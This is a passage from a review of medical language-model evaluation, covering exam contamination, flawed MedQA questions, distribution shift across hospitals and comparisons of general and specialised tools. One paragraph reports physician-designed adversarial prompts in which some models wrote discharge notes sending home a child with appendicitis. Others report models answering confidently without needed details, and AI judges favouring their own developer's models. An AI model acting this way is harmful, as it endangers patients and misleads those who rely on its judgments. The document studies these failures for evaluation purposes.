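In a further experiment, Gu and colleagues kept the right answer but replaced the wrong options, one by one, with options from other questions. GPT-5's score without images fell steadily, reaching 20.0%, the level of chance with five options, when all four wrong options had been replaced. A model that had memorised only the right answer could still have picked it from the new list, so the extra marks seem to have come from the original combination of options. That combination may have been in the training data, or the model may have learned which diagnosis examiners tend to surround with those alternatives. With the image present, the same replacements raised the score to 90.9%, since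 unrelated options are easy to rule out.

GPT-4o, by contrast, scored only 3.4% on the 175 questions without images because it usually refused to answer and said that it could not see a picture. It therefore ranks last by accuracy, although a doctor who asked about a missing scan would want to be told that the model could not see it.

The results with swapped images are harder to interpret. For each of the 40 questions, Gu and colleagues found a picture online that matched one of the wrong options, which made that option correct. They attribute the fall in accuracy to memorised links between images and answers. But a model that ignored the new picture would have kept its old answer and scored close to zero, whereas GPT-5 was right about half the time. Some of its mistakes also look like ordinary misreading. When a scan of a cerebral aneurysm replaced one of a brain malformation, all five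 models in the published example answered Paget disease, which matched neither picture.

Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read than the old ones. They also say that memorisation of public questions may be unintentional, and that an educated guess is not unreasonable when a question contains so little text. Newer models did better than older ones even under the stricter conditions, and Gu and colleagues accept this as evidence of real but modest progress. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of these effects in current models is uncertain.

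### Questions that models have already seen

MedQA's questions were collected from public websites in 2020, so any later model may have trained on them, a problem researchers call contamination. Outsiders cannot check for it directly because the companies behind the leading closed models do not disclose their training data.

Nananukul and Kejriwal looked indirectly for signs that models had memorized exam questions. They showed each model only the answer options and asked it to write the question they belonged to. The best models produced a matching question about a quarter of the time, and the weakest did so 9.3% of the time. Memory is one explanation, but a capable model can sometimes infer the question from distinctive options. Four inherited bleeding disorders, for instance, suggest a patient who bruises easily.

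On average, the models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct, 81.0% of those they could not, and 82.3% overall. If memory explained the whole difference between the two groups, it would have raised the overall score by about 1.3 points. The true effect could be smaller, because easy questions are easier both to answer and to reconstruct, or larger, because a model may remember the answer to a question it cannot reconstruct.

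New questions offer a more direct check. In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026) had six leading models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, write difficult questions in the style of US specialist exams. A panel of the same six models removed those it judged illogical or medically wrong, leaving 300. None of these closely matched any question in the public collections, and the models scored between 85.7% and 91.7% on them.

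Five physicians answered 90 of these questions and got 85.6% right. At least three of the six models were right on 94.4% of the same questions. The difference was not statistically significant, and the comparison favours the models because it pools six of them, while physicians from a few specialties had to answer questions from many. The larger weakness is that models both wrote and approved the questions. If all six make the same error, a question with a wrong answer key could pass the panel, and every model's wrong answer would then be marked correct.

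The models answered nearly nine in ten new questions correctly, so memorisation of old questions probably explains only a small part of their high scores.

### Faulty questions

Even a model with perfect medical knowledge could not reliably score 100% on MedQA, because some of its questions lack information needed to answer them. Liu and colleagues, who also used MedQA in their steering experiments, traced the 63 questions (of 1,273) that OpenAI's o1 got wrong back to their source websites. Of these, 14 originally came with a figure that MedQA leaves out, and 12 were ambiguous and the websites have since corrected them. These 26 questions account for 41% of the errors.

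One of the 14 questions asks about a patient's pressure-volume loop, a graph of how the heart fills and empties, and says that the loop "is shown", but MedQA doesn't include the graph. An ambiguous question describes a three-month-old with a heart murmur and trouble feeding, and asks for the underlying cause. The options include a chromosome deletion and alcohol during pregnancy. The corrected version adds that the baby's muscles cramp when someone takes her blood pressure, which points to the deletion, but MedQA still has the uncorrected version.

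Leaving out the 26 faulty questions would raise o1's accuracy from 95.1% to 97.0%. But Liu and colleagues traced only the wrong answers, so faulty questions that o1 happened to get right remain in the total. If $M$ is the number of faulty questions that a model missed and $g$ its chance of getting such a question right, the expected number of lucky passes is

$$M \times \frac{g}{1 - g}$$

If o1 guessed at random among four options ($g = 0.25$), the 14 questions with missing figures imply about five others that it answered correctly without the figure. If it did as well as GPT-5 did on the NEJM quizzes without images ($g = 0.676$), there would be about 29. Excluding these too would leave the corrected score at 97.0%. The larger concern is that these correct answers hide the model's failure to ask for the missing figure. Neither o1 nor o3-mini flagged any of the faulty questions the audit found,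 and GPT-5.2 flagged only a few.

Answer keys can also be wrong. In the study by Nananukul and Kejriwal, all 12 models missed the same 107 of 3,076 questions across four collections. On 94 of the 107, at least eight models chose the same answer. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the 107 and judged the key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65. No clinician has confirmed these judgments, and models trained on similar text can share a mistake. Only 12 of the 107 questions came from MedQA.

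Small differences between leading models therefore mean little. The top four models in that study scored within 0.7 points of each other on MedQA, while Liu and colleagues found faults in 2% of its questions. Larger differences are more trustworthy, since removing 125 suspect questions did not change the order of the 12 models.

### Harder material than exams

An exam question presents a case in which someone has already chosen the relevant facts. It cannot show whether a model stays accurate in another hospital or when a patient types the question. Models already do worse on several tasks than on exam questions, even when those tasks involve neither of these changes.

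Wu and colleagues used BRIDGE, a set of 87 clinical-text tasks, to compare answers with and without written reasoning. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the best models, scored only 44.8 out of 100. This is an average over very different tasks, so it does not mean the model would misdiagnose more than half of patients. The model is also old, but the score shows that a model can have a lot of medical knowledge and still read medical records inaccurately. Zhao and colleagues found a similar contrast in models that recalled guidelines almost perfectly but often failed to apply them to real laboratory reports.

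Higher exam scores also do not guarantee better performance on related work. GPT-5 beat GPT-4o by 17 points on the JAMA image questions, but it did slightly worse on all five measures of quality when Gu and colleagues had both models draft chest X-ray reports.

Rao and colleagues (2026) at Mass General Brigham tested how 21 general-purpose models reason as a case unfolds. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, the researchers presented 29 standardised cases in stages, and medical students scored each response against the MSD Manual, a reference work. Overall scores, which combined five areas of clinical reasoning, ranged from 0.64 to 0.78. The weakest area was differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the early findings. 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early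 clinical diagnostic uncertainty* reports that every model failed more than 80% of these questions.

A response "failed" here if it was not fully correct. A list that omits one of five conditions counts the same as a list that is entirely wrong, so the figure overstates how often a model would mislead a doctor. The result still shows a weakness that exams rarely test, because a MedQA question supplies the possible diagnoses and the model only has to choose from them.

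Open conversations also show how often a model answers without enough information. HealthBench is a collection of health conversations that evaluators grade against criteria written by physicians. Handler and colleagues selected HealthBench questions that seemed low-risk but lacked details a doctor would want. GPT-5.4 gave a confident or specific answer to 73% of them with no follow-up question, and DeepSeek-R1 did so for 96%. When a question contained signs of an emergency, the rates were much lower, between 5% and 36%.

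The same study included prompts that physicians designed to push models into unsafe answers. One described a five-year-old with fever and classic signs of appendicitis, and told the model to write notes sending the child home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 complied, while Gemini 2.5 Pro refused. A tired doctor could write a similar prompt in good faith.

Free-text answers need a grader, and the choice of grader affects the result. Afrasyab cut off half of the last user message in HealthBench conversations and had four language models judge whether each response dealt properly with the missing information. Of 50 responses, the AI judges approved between 66% and 84%, while two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%. The AI judges may therefore be too lenient, though one clinician's approval rate was within their range. The AI judges also tended to favour models from their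 own developer, enough to change which model looked safest. Multiple-choice exams avoid this problem because a program can check the chosen letter.

### General models and specialised medical tools

Many physicians use tools built for medicine instead of a general chatbot. OpenEvidence estimates that 40% of physicians use its tool, which draws on medical literature and cites its sources. Oermann and colleagues compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with the general models GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On MedQA, all three general models beat OpenEvidence (89.6%) and UpToDate (88.4%). On HealthBench, the general models scored between 77.0% and 88.0%, while the specialised tools scored 62.6% and 61.3%.

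In *Generalist Versus Specialist*, Spichak (2026) describes the dispute that followed. Peer reviewers had objected that the general models might have trained on the answers to the public questions. OpenEvidence angrily made the same objection, accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest and demanded a retraction. Oermann stands by the study and says he and his colleagues disclosed their interests as the rules required. Such contamination alone probably does not explain a gap of about eight points on MedQA, because familiarity seems to have added little to the scores in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study. The HealthBench result is less secure, because a panel of three AI models graded the answers.

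In response to the reviewers, the researchers added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Three physicians from a group of 12 ranked each set of answers for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, without knowing which system had written them. The general models again ranked higher. This is the strongest part of the study because these queries cannot have been in a public exam collection. Two outside experts whom Spichak interviewed also thought it was the strongest part.

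UpToDate objected that the study had a small sample and no rigorous reference standard, so the ranking reflects what the physicians believed to be right. The researchers also published only some of the questions. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who took no part in the study, noted that general models write more fluently, which helps them in an overall ranking. As the laypeople's ratings in the previous section showed, a well-written answer is not always the most accurate, though physicians are better placed to tell the difference.

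A later study found the opposite, ranking OpenEvidence above the general models. The company helped design the study's data collection and paid the physicians who judged the answers. With one contested study on each side, it is unclear which kind of system better answers doctors' everyday questions. Which is better may also depend on the question. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at the Shapiro Center for Research and Education, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case.

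Models with extra medical training can also score well on an exam while relying heavily on its answer options. MedGemma 27B, an open model that Google adapted for medicine, scored 92.0% on MedQA in Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests, ahead of two much larger general models. But when they withheld the answer options, the two MedGemma models lost 37.6 and 40.0 points, more than any other model. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training makes a model rely more on the options. On one newer set of questions, however, two general models lost more than either MedGemma model.

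None of these comparisons followed patients. Ghassemi told Spichak that there is not enough evidence to claim that any of the systems improves patient outcomes. A tool with a high exam score could do harm if its fluent answers discourage doctors from checking its sources, so a lower-scoring tool whose sources doctors do check could do more good.

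## Why results from one hospital or population may not hold in another

A hospital that adopts a language model usually relies on tests done elsewhere, on different patients and records. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or test a model and the data it processes in use. Some shifts need only a simple correction, but others make a model useless, so the hospital needs to know which kind it has.

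### Three kinds of distribution shift

Let $x$ be what the model reads about a patient, such as a clinic note, and let $y$ be 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. The probability of meeting a patient with a given record and a given disease status splits in two ways:

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

Each kind of shift changes a different part of this equation.

- The mix of patients changes (covariate shift). $P(x)$ differs but $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. A model built on middle-aged patients moves to a hospital with many 90-year-olds. A given record means what it did before, but the model has seen few records like these.
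- The disease becomes rarer or commoner (prevalence shift). $P(y)$ differs but $P(x \mid y)$ stays the same. Ill patients look as they did before, and there are simply fewer or more of them.
- The same record comes to mean something else (concept shift). $P(y \mid x)$ differs. In one hospital, a note that doesn't mention fever means that a nurse found a normal temperature. In another, it means that nobody measured it.

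These kinds of change overlap. When a disease becomes rarer, a patient with any given record is less likely to have it, so $P(y \mid x)$ changes too. A hospital that knows how common the disease is can calculate that change, but it has to ask how its staff write notes to learn what it means when a note doesn't mention fever.

### How prevalence affects a positive result

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it clears. If $\pi$ is the prevalence, the share of positive results that are right is

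$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi}{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - \pi)}$$

PPV stands for positive predictive value. Suppose a model that flags notes for a disease has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and two clinics each use it on 1,000 patients.

| | Prevalence 20% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 200 | 20 |
| Ill patients flagged | 180 | 18 |
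| Healthy patients flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Positive results that are right | 69% | 16% |

A positive result from the same model is probably right in the first clinic but probably wrong in the second. If researchers tested the model on equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, 90% of its positive results would be right, which is even further from what the second clinic would see.

If only the prevalence differs, a clinic can correct the model's probabilities without retraining it. For a patient to whom the model gives probability $p$ at the old prevalence $\pi$, the corrected probability $p'$ at the new prevalence $\pi'$ satisfies

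$$\frac{p'}{1 - p'} = \frac{p}{1 - p} \times \frac{\pi' / (1 - \pi')}{\pi / (1 - \pi)}$$

With $p = 0.69$, $\pi = 0.2$ and $\pi' = 0.02$, this gives about 0.16, as in the table. The correction fails if the ill patients themselves differ between settings. A specialist clinic tends to see more advanced disease, which is easier to detect, so a model tested there may also have lower sensitivity in general practice.

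### Ranking patients and estimating their risk

A model can rank patients correctly by risk and still give each of them the wrong probability. The AUC measures only the ranking. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and how often the event occurs. If every predicted risk is halved, the AUC stays the same, but a doctor who treats everyone above 10% will miss patients whose predicted risk was previously between 10% and 20%.

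*Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues, 2026) describes RAVEN, a model that ranked patients fairly well but was badly calibrated. RAVEN uses language-model methods but learns from coded health records instead of text, and predicts the diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results of a patient's next visit. The researchers trained it on patient records from NYU Langone Health in New York and used it to forecast seven diseases. Its average AUC for a first diagnosis within two years was 0.780.

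To check the probabilities themselves, they used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \text{skill} = 1 - \frac{B}{B_{\text{average}}}$$

$B_{\text{average}}$ is the score from giving every patient the average risk. RAVEN's mean skill was −0.152, so its probabilities were worse than that simple guess. The researchers then adjusted each raw score $s$ with a formula known as Platt scaling:

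$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as + b)}}$$

They chose $a$ and $b$ on a separate group of patients. The mean calibration error fell from 1.3 percentage points to less than 0.1, and the AUC did not change because the formula keeps patients in the same order of predicted risk. An error of 1.3 points matters because the diseases are rare. Heart failure, for example, followed only 1.1% of the two-year predictions. Even after the adjustment, mean skill was 0.015, barely better than predicting the average risk for every patient.

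The adjustment used patients from the same health system, so another hospital would have to estimate its own $a$ and $b$. Estimating them takes far less data than training a model. But the adjustment cannot correct a bad ranking, so a hospital should check both the ranking and the adjustment.

### Similar accuracy with different errors

A model can also score equally well at two institutions while making different mistakes. *Hazard-aware adaptations bridge the generalization gap in large language models* compares notes from more than 100 US Veterans Affairs (VA) sites with MIMIC-III, a public collection of records from a Boston hospital that many studies of medical models use. A language model extracted patients' smoking history in five tasks. Prompts rewritten to address errors the researchers had seen worked better across institutions than plain ones. Their average F1 (where 1 means no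 missed or false findings) was 0.86 on the VA notes and 0.85 on MIMIC-III.

They then classified the errors in 2,955 notes and outputs by hazard, meaning a feature of the notes or the task that can mislead the model. For each hazard they compared how common it was at each institution and how often errors followed. This amounts to splitting the error rate in two:

$$P(\text{error from a hazard}) = P(\text{hazard}) \times P(\text{error} \mid \text{hazard})$$

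Suppose a hazard causes errors in 6% of notes at one hospital and 3% at another. The hazard may be more common at the first hospital, occurring in 20% of notes compared with 10% at the second, while the model errs in 30% of affected notes at both. The hospitals' data then differ, but the model handles the hazard equally well. Alternatively, the hazard may occur in 10% of notes at both hospitals, while the model errs in 60% of affected notes at the first and 30% at the second. In that case, the model has failed to generalise.

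VA notes contained more templated text, the standard wording that software inserts into every note, so the model made more errors caused by such text there. But errors caused by conflicts between the task's rules and the model's usual behaviour were more frequent at the institution whose notes had not been used to develop the prompts, even though such conflicts were about equally common at both institutions. For example, the task might count someone who stopped smoking last week as a current smoker, while the model would usually call that person a former smoker.

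The two patterns need different remedies. A hospital can remove templates from its notes before the model reads them, while a failure to generalise requires new instructions and a new test. The overall scores would not have revealed either pattern. A single score for more than 100 sites can also hide poor performance at a few of them.

The researchers also used the system to identify people eligible for lung cancer screening, since eligibility depends on smoking history. It identified 59% of the veterans who later developed lung cancer as eligible, compared with 8% for the VA's current tools. These figures come from real national data, but they do not show how many other veterans the system would wrongly classify as eligible.

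### A 2024 model in four hospitals

Earlier results were much less even. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization in Healthcare AI*, studied ClinicLLM, a BERT model with 109 million weights. BERT models are an older, smaller kind of language model that can classify text but does not write answers. ClinicLLM had been trained on 7.2 million notes from a four-hospital system serving New York City. The researchers trained it further on admission notes to predict which patients would be readmitted within 30 days of discharge, then tested it on new patients from the second half of 2021.

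| Hospital | Notes used for the further training | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102,275 | 0.746 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 51,545 | 0.730 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 4,502 | 0.699 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 3,451 | 0.512 | 0.42 |

At Hospital 4, the model performed barely better than chance. Too few training notes may be part of the reason, but Hospital 3 had only about a thousand more. When the researchers trained the model on equal numbers of notes from Hospitals 1 and 2, it still performed better at Hospital 1.

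All four hospitals had supplied training notes, so this was not external validation, and the date of the notes seems to have mattered as much as the place. The AUC was 0.709 on a random sample of Hospital 4's notes from the same years as the training data. A hospital relying on that result would have adopted a model that was about to stop working. The random sample may also have been easier because some of its patients could have had other notes in the training data. Hospital 4 is small, so the later test probably included few of its patients, and the AUC of 0.512 is a rough figure.

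Performance also varied between patient groups. The AUC was 0.808 for patients aged 18 to 35 and 0.648 for those over 60, although the older group had the most training notes. It was 0.748 for patients with few other illnesses and 0.581 for those with the most. The difference between Black patients (0.717) and white patients (0.727) was small. The AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, so some of the drop among older and sicker patients may occur because patients who are all at high risk are hard to rank.

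Relative to chance, the model also did worse for the sickest patients than for the healthiest on the area under the precision-recall curve. A random ranking scores about as high on this measure as the group's readmission rate, which was 33% for the sickest and 9% for the healthiest. The model scored 0.43 for the sickest and 0.24 for the healthiest, or about 1.3 and 2.6 times chance. Rahman and colleagues cite the higher unadjusted score to suggest that the model was comparatively good at finding readmissions among the sickest patients.

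The researchers tried several remedies. Training a separate version on each hospital's own notes improved calibration at all four hospitals. It raised the AUC at Hospital 4 from 0.512 to 0.572, which is still poor, and made almost no difference to the AUC at the two large hospitals. Adding similar notes from other hospitals raised the AUC at Hospital 4 from 0.709 to 0.748 on the random sample, but made the model slightly worse at both small hospitals on the later patients.

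### Newer language models on outside notes

Larger language models seem to lose less performance than BERT models when tested on notes from new sources. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine*, trained both kinds to mark medical problems, treatments, tests and drugs in clinical notes from MIMIC-III and from MTSamples, a public set of transcribed reports. They then tested the models on other notes from these two collections and on notes from two others. The table gives F1 scores that count an answer as correct only if the model marked exactly the right words.

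| Test notes | Used in training | Language model | BERT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | Yes | 0.865 | 0.807 |
| MTSamples | Yes | 0.870 | 0.827 |
| I2B2 | No | 0.863 | 0.768 |
| UT Physicians | No | 0.852 | 0.692 |

The language model led by about five points on the familiar collections and by 10 to 16 on the new ones. The article also gives the language model's MIMIC-III score as 0.856, but this does not change the pattern. Some of the I2B2 notes come from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC, which may be why the BERT model's score fell less there. UT Physicians is therefore the better test, and the language model's score fell by less than two points on it.

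These results depend on the extra training. Without it, the same model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, scored only 0.256 on the UT Physicians notes, far below any trained BERT model. Strict scoring accounts for part of that gap. The researchers examined 200 errors from a trained version, and in 45% of them the model had found the right item but marked a word too many or too few.

Few hospitals can share notes to train a model together, so Li and colleagues tested federated learning. In this method, each hospital trains the model on its own notes and sends only the changes to the weights to a central computer, which combines them. A model trained this way across three collections of notes scored 0.730 on notes from Yale New Haven Health, which had supplied no training data. The untrained model scored 0.397, and one trained on the pooled notes scored 0.733. The Yale result is encouraging,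 but the test was very small, with 291 sentences from four patients' records.

Pooling notes from more hospitals did not always improve performance. Adding the third collection lowered the pooled model's score on MIMIC-III from 0.856 to 0.840, perhaps because the new notes differed in style or had noisier labels.

Some models that read brain scans transferred less well to new data. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of dementia and milder memory problems. In one study, a model sorted people into Alzheimer's disease, mild impairment and normal with 94% accuracy on the original collection of scans, but only 86% and 89% on two others. The 94% was probably too high, because the researchers had used the test scans to pick the best version of the model.

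Another model predicted patients' scores on a short memory and thinking test. Its $R^2$, the share of the variation in scores that it explained, fell from 0.90 to 0.25 on outside scans. $R^2$ compares a model's squared error with how much the scores vary:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the scores}}$$

It can therefore fall just because the new patients are more alike. For that to explain the whole drop, the variance would have to be about 13% of what it was ($0.10/0.75 \approx 0.13$), so the model's predictions almost certainly got worse too.

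### Models trained on coded records

Health records also contain codes for diagnoses, drugs and test results, and hospitals use different codes for the same thing. To measure how much this matters, Guo, Vettese and colleagues (2026, *PORTER*) trained two models on the records of 2.1 million patients at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. One learned a fixed list of codes. The other, PORTER, uses a text description of each event, so it can process events whose codes were not in its training data. Both reached an average AUC of 0.884 across 74 prediction tasks at the Toronto hospital.

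The researchers then kept the same patients and outcomes and changed only the names of the events, from a standard vocabulary to the hospital's own. PORTER's AUC fell to 0.848, while a model trained on the hospital's own names reached 0.873. Because only the names had changed, this loss came entirely from how the record was written. The fixed-list model could not run on the renamed records.

The researchers then applied both models to a later version of MIMIC, whose patients are adults. PORTER scored 0.823 on average, surprisingly close to the fixed-list model's 0.810, given that the fixed-list model had to discard 69% of the events because they were not on its list. A version of PORTER that replaced each description with random numbers still scored 0.812, so the meaning of the descriptions added only about 0.01. The researchers also trained the last step of each prediction on Boston patients,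 which may have made up for much of the performance the models lost in the move.

In *Bridging the EHR Divide*, Zhang (2026) took models trained on the insurance records of nearly 4 million people in Taiwan, trained them further on US patients in MIMIC, and compared each with a model trained only on MIMIC. RAVEN had the hardest test, because Gao and colleagues applied it to Stanford Medicine's records without training it on them. Differences in coding also meant that it could use only 25% of the rows of data there.

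| Move | Prediction | AUC of the moved model | AUC of a locally trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PORTER, Toronto to Boston | Average of 36 outcomes | 0.823 | 0.848 |
| Taiwan to Boston | Death within 90 days | 0.914 | 0.924 |
| Taiwan to Boston | Stay of a week or more | 0.833 | 0.855 |
| Taiwan to Boston | Readmission within 30 days | 0.633 | 0.637 |
| RAVEN, New York to Stanford | High blood pressure | 0.705 | 0.718 |
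| RAVEN, New York to Stanford | Lupus | 0.763 | 0.793 |
| RAVEN, New York to Stanford | Pancreatic cancer | 0.786 | 0.885 |

The transferred models came second every time, but often by a small margin. A baseline model that learned only from MIMIC's outcome labels, with no earlier training in either country, reached 0.888 for deaths and 0.785 for long stays. Compared with this baseline, earlier training in Taiwan gave about 70% of the benefit of the same training on local patients. Transferred models may therefore still be the best choice for a hospital with few records of its own.

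RAVEN's figures are somewhat optimistic because, for each disease, the table gives the best result from three versions tested at Stanford, and a hospital could not have known in advance which version would do best. The lupus result is also based on only 20 cases, with a 95% interval from 0.661 to 0.872.

These models forecast better than a language model that reads the same history as text. On the New York patients, RAVEN had an average AUC of 0.780, while MedGemma 27B, which had no special training for the task, had 0.659. High exam scores do not seem to help a language model much in predicting who will fall ill.

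### Other countries and languages

Most public collections of clinical notes come from the United States. In *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing*, Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues (2026) tested how models trained on these notes perform at a cancer hospital network in Pakistan. They trained four medical models, including ClinicalBERT, to find medical terms and answer questions about notes. Doctors in Pakistan labelled 200 local notes for comparison.

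The medical models scored lower on the Pakistani notes than on the US ones, by at least 15% in F1 for finding terms and at least 35% in answering questions. Training them on the Pakistani notes raised F1 by 7.5% to 15% and question-answering scores by 27% to 53%. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), with no local training, scored 3% to 17% higher on the Pakistani notes than on the US ones.

ChatGPT did not do worse on the Pakistani notes, which suggests that the medical models' scores did not fall simply because those notes were harder. The medical models had probably learned patterns specific to US notes, or to the people who labelled them, while ChatGPT's broader training made it less dependent on those patterns. The question-answering scores measure word overlap with the expected answer, so a correct answer in different words loses points. The local test was also small, since the researchers kept only a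 fifth of the labelled data for it.

Results in other languages are mixed. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without extra training, extracted infections and vaccinations from Japanese primary care notes with an F1 of 0.875. An open Gemma model trained on 500 notes scored 0.906, but the difference was not significant. A clinic that cannot send notes to an outside company could therefore run its own model, although the study tested both models only on notes from the same source as the training data.

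In one of the studies that Adiniaev and colleagues reviewed, raters judged answers from three chatbots about mild cognitive impairment. The English answers on treatment scored higher for accuracy than the Chinese ones, and the English educational answers scored higher for clarity and specificity. But a different group of five people rated the answers in each language, so the English raters may have been more generous. To tell whether the answers or the raters differed, the researchers would have needed bilingual raters who scored both sets.

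### Changing only the description of the patient

Real groups of patients differ in illness as well as in age or race, which weakens comparisons between them. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing one detail in an otherwise identical case, as Ahsan and Wallace did with race in hospital notes. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) used this method to test six models, none of them among the leading ones, on 150 MedQA questions. They added a sentence before each question that described the patient as male or female and as white, Black or Hispanic, then compared the model's answer with its answer to the original question.

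The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons, or 20.3%. MedGemma 27B, the most accurate model, changed its answer least often, in 16.0% of cases. This instability is worrying, but it is not a measure of bias, because the added sentence also gave an age and could clash with the case. The age was usually 45 when the question did not state one, so a question about a newborn would begin by describing a 45-year-old. The sentence was also added to a question about a study's statistics, which had no patient.

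Some answers would also have changed between runs even without the added sentence. A better test of racial bias would compare the answers for Black and white patients, since both versions contain the same extra sentence. Purkayastha and colleagues call their own method a stress test rather than a clean experiment. They also used language models to look for stereotypes in the explanations, and no clinician checked the results.

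Besides ignoring irrelevant details, a model should respond to relevant ones. The researchers tested this by asking each model to make the smallest realistic change to a case that would make a specified incorrect option correct. In one question, the right dose of heparin for a patient weighing 50 kg was $60 \times 50 \times 0.5 = 1{,}500$ units. MedGemma changed the weight to 100 kg, which made 3,000 units correct. Only 25.3% of the 900 attempts succeeded. Many of the attempts may have been impossible, because the researchers always targeted the first incorrect option, whether or not a small change could make it correct.

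Adiniaev and colleagues cite evidence that differences in communication style alone can change a model's advice on how urgently a patient needs care. They note that none of the 11 dementia studies tested this, even though people with memory problems and their carers vary widely in how they describe symptoms. A difference in style between test cases and real messages is a covariate shift that tests with tidy vignettes cannot detect. For example, a model might judge the urgency of chest pain correctly from a textbook sentence but underrate it in a hurried message full of typing errors.

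### One external validation or repeated local tests

Researchers disagree about how much a successful test at an outside hospital proves. The traditional view is that passing one shows that a model generalises. Van Calster and colleagues argue the opposite in their 2023 paper, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. If performance varies between hospitals and over time, one outside test gives only one of a wide range of possible results, so each hospital needs to test the model on its own patients and keep testing it.

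A little arithmetic shows what each kind of test can do. Suppose a model's true AUC varies between hospitals with standard deviation $\tau$, and that chance in a test of $n$ patients adds variance $\sigma^2/n$. If a second hospital uses the first hospital's result to predict its own AUC, the error has variance

$$2\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Testing more patients at the first hospital shrinks only the last term. With $\tau = 0.05$, even an unlimited number of patients would leave a 95% margin of about ±0.14. Testing at many hospitals gives a precise estimate of the average, but reduces the margin only to about ±0.10 because the next hospital may differ from that average. A local test removes $\tau$ from the margin.

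Many hospitals have too few patients for a precise local test. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026) used Dutch records of a heart valve procedure after which about 3% of patients die within 30 days. The smallest of the five hospitals treated 1,672 patients between 2013 and 2023, of whom about 45 died. By a standard approximation, an AUC of 0.70 measured on these patients has a margin of error of about ±0.09. This hospital would therefore learn hardly more from eleven years of its own data than from a good set of outside tests.

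Tests at several outside hospitals and local tests work best together. The outside tests show how much performance varies, and can rule out a model that fails often. A local test shows whether something has gone badly wrong on site and where to set the alert threshold. For the updated Epic sepsis model, that threshold differed widely between hospitals. Local tests have to be repeated because performance can fall over time, as it did at Hospital 4 in New York.

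Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that an outside test is also hard to interpret unless researchers first decide which patients the model is for. A poor result could mean that the model is faulty or that the outside patients were unlike those it was built for. Their method separates these explanations. If the model is meant for the original hospitals, researchers give each outside patient a weight so that the outside group as a whole resembles the original one. If $m(x)$ is the estimated probability that a patient with record $x$ comes from the original data, the weight is proportional to

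$$\frac{m(x)}{1 - m(x)}$$

Researchers can test a model on patients from another hospital or population and give more weight to those who resemble the original patients. If the model still does badly, differences in patient characteristics are not the reason. The model may have learned quirks of its training data, or there may be a concept shift, in which the relationship between patient characteristics and outcomes differs in the new setting.

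If the model is meant for use at the outside hospital, every patient there counts equally, but the researchers split those patients into those who resemble the original patients and those who do not. They measure resemblance with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a patient's data and then reconstructs it. Once trained on the original patients, the network reconstructs data well for similar patients and badly for unusual ones. The original hospitals can share this network without sharing any patient's record.

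The researchers built a simple model for deaths after the valve procedure using data from four of the hospitals, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each hospital. In four of the five rounds, the model did worse at the test hospital than at the four it was built on. After weighting, the gap shrank or disappeared in three of those four rounds, so without weighting, a difference in patients would have looked like a fault in the model. At the remaining hospital a gap persisted, which suggests a fault in the model or a difference that the recorded data do not capture.

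In every round, the model's errors were larger for unusual patients. At one hospital, errors rose gradually as patients became more unusual, then jumped for the most unusual tenth. That hospital could use the model but withhold its predictions for that tenth. Part of the difference may come from measuring error with the Brier score. If the model gives every patient the average risk $r$, the score is $r(1 - r)$, which is 0.03 at a death rate of 3% and 0.09 at 10%. If unusual patients die more often, their score will be worse even when the model is no less accurate.

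The method suits a model with about 15 recorded characteristics and a known set of original patients. A hospital that buys a closed language model has neither. It can still compare its own notes with those used in a published test, for instance by length, language, patients' ages and the share of templated text. It can then check the model first on the kinds of notes that the test did not cover.

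## What happens when members of the public ask for medical advice

A hospital can check a model on its own notes before using it, but a public chatbot has to work with whatever a worried person thinks to type. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within weeks the company reported that about 40 million people a day were using it, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

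### A randomised study with 1,298 people

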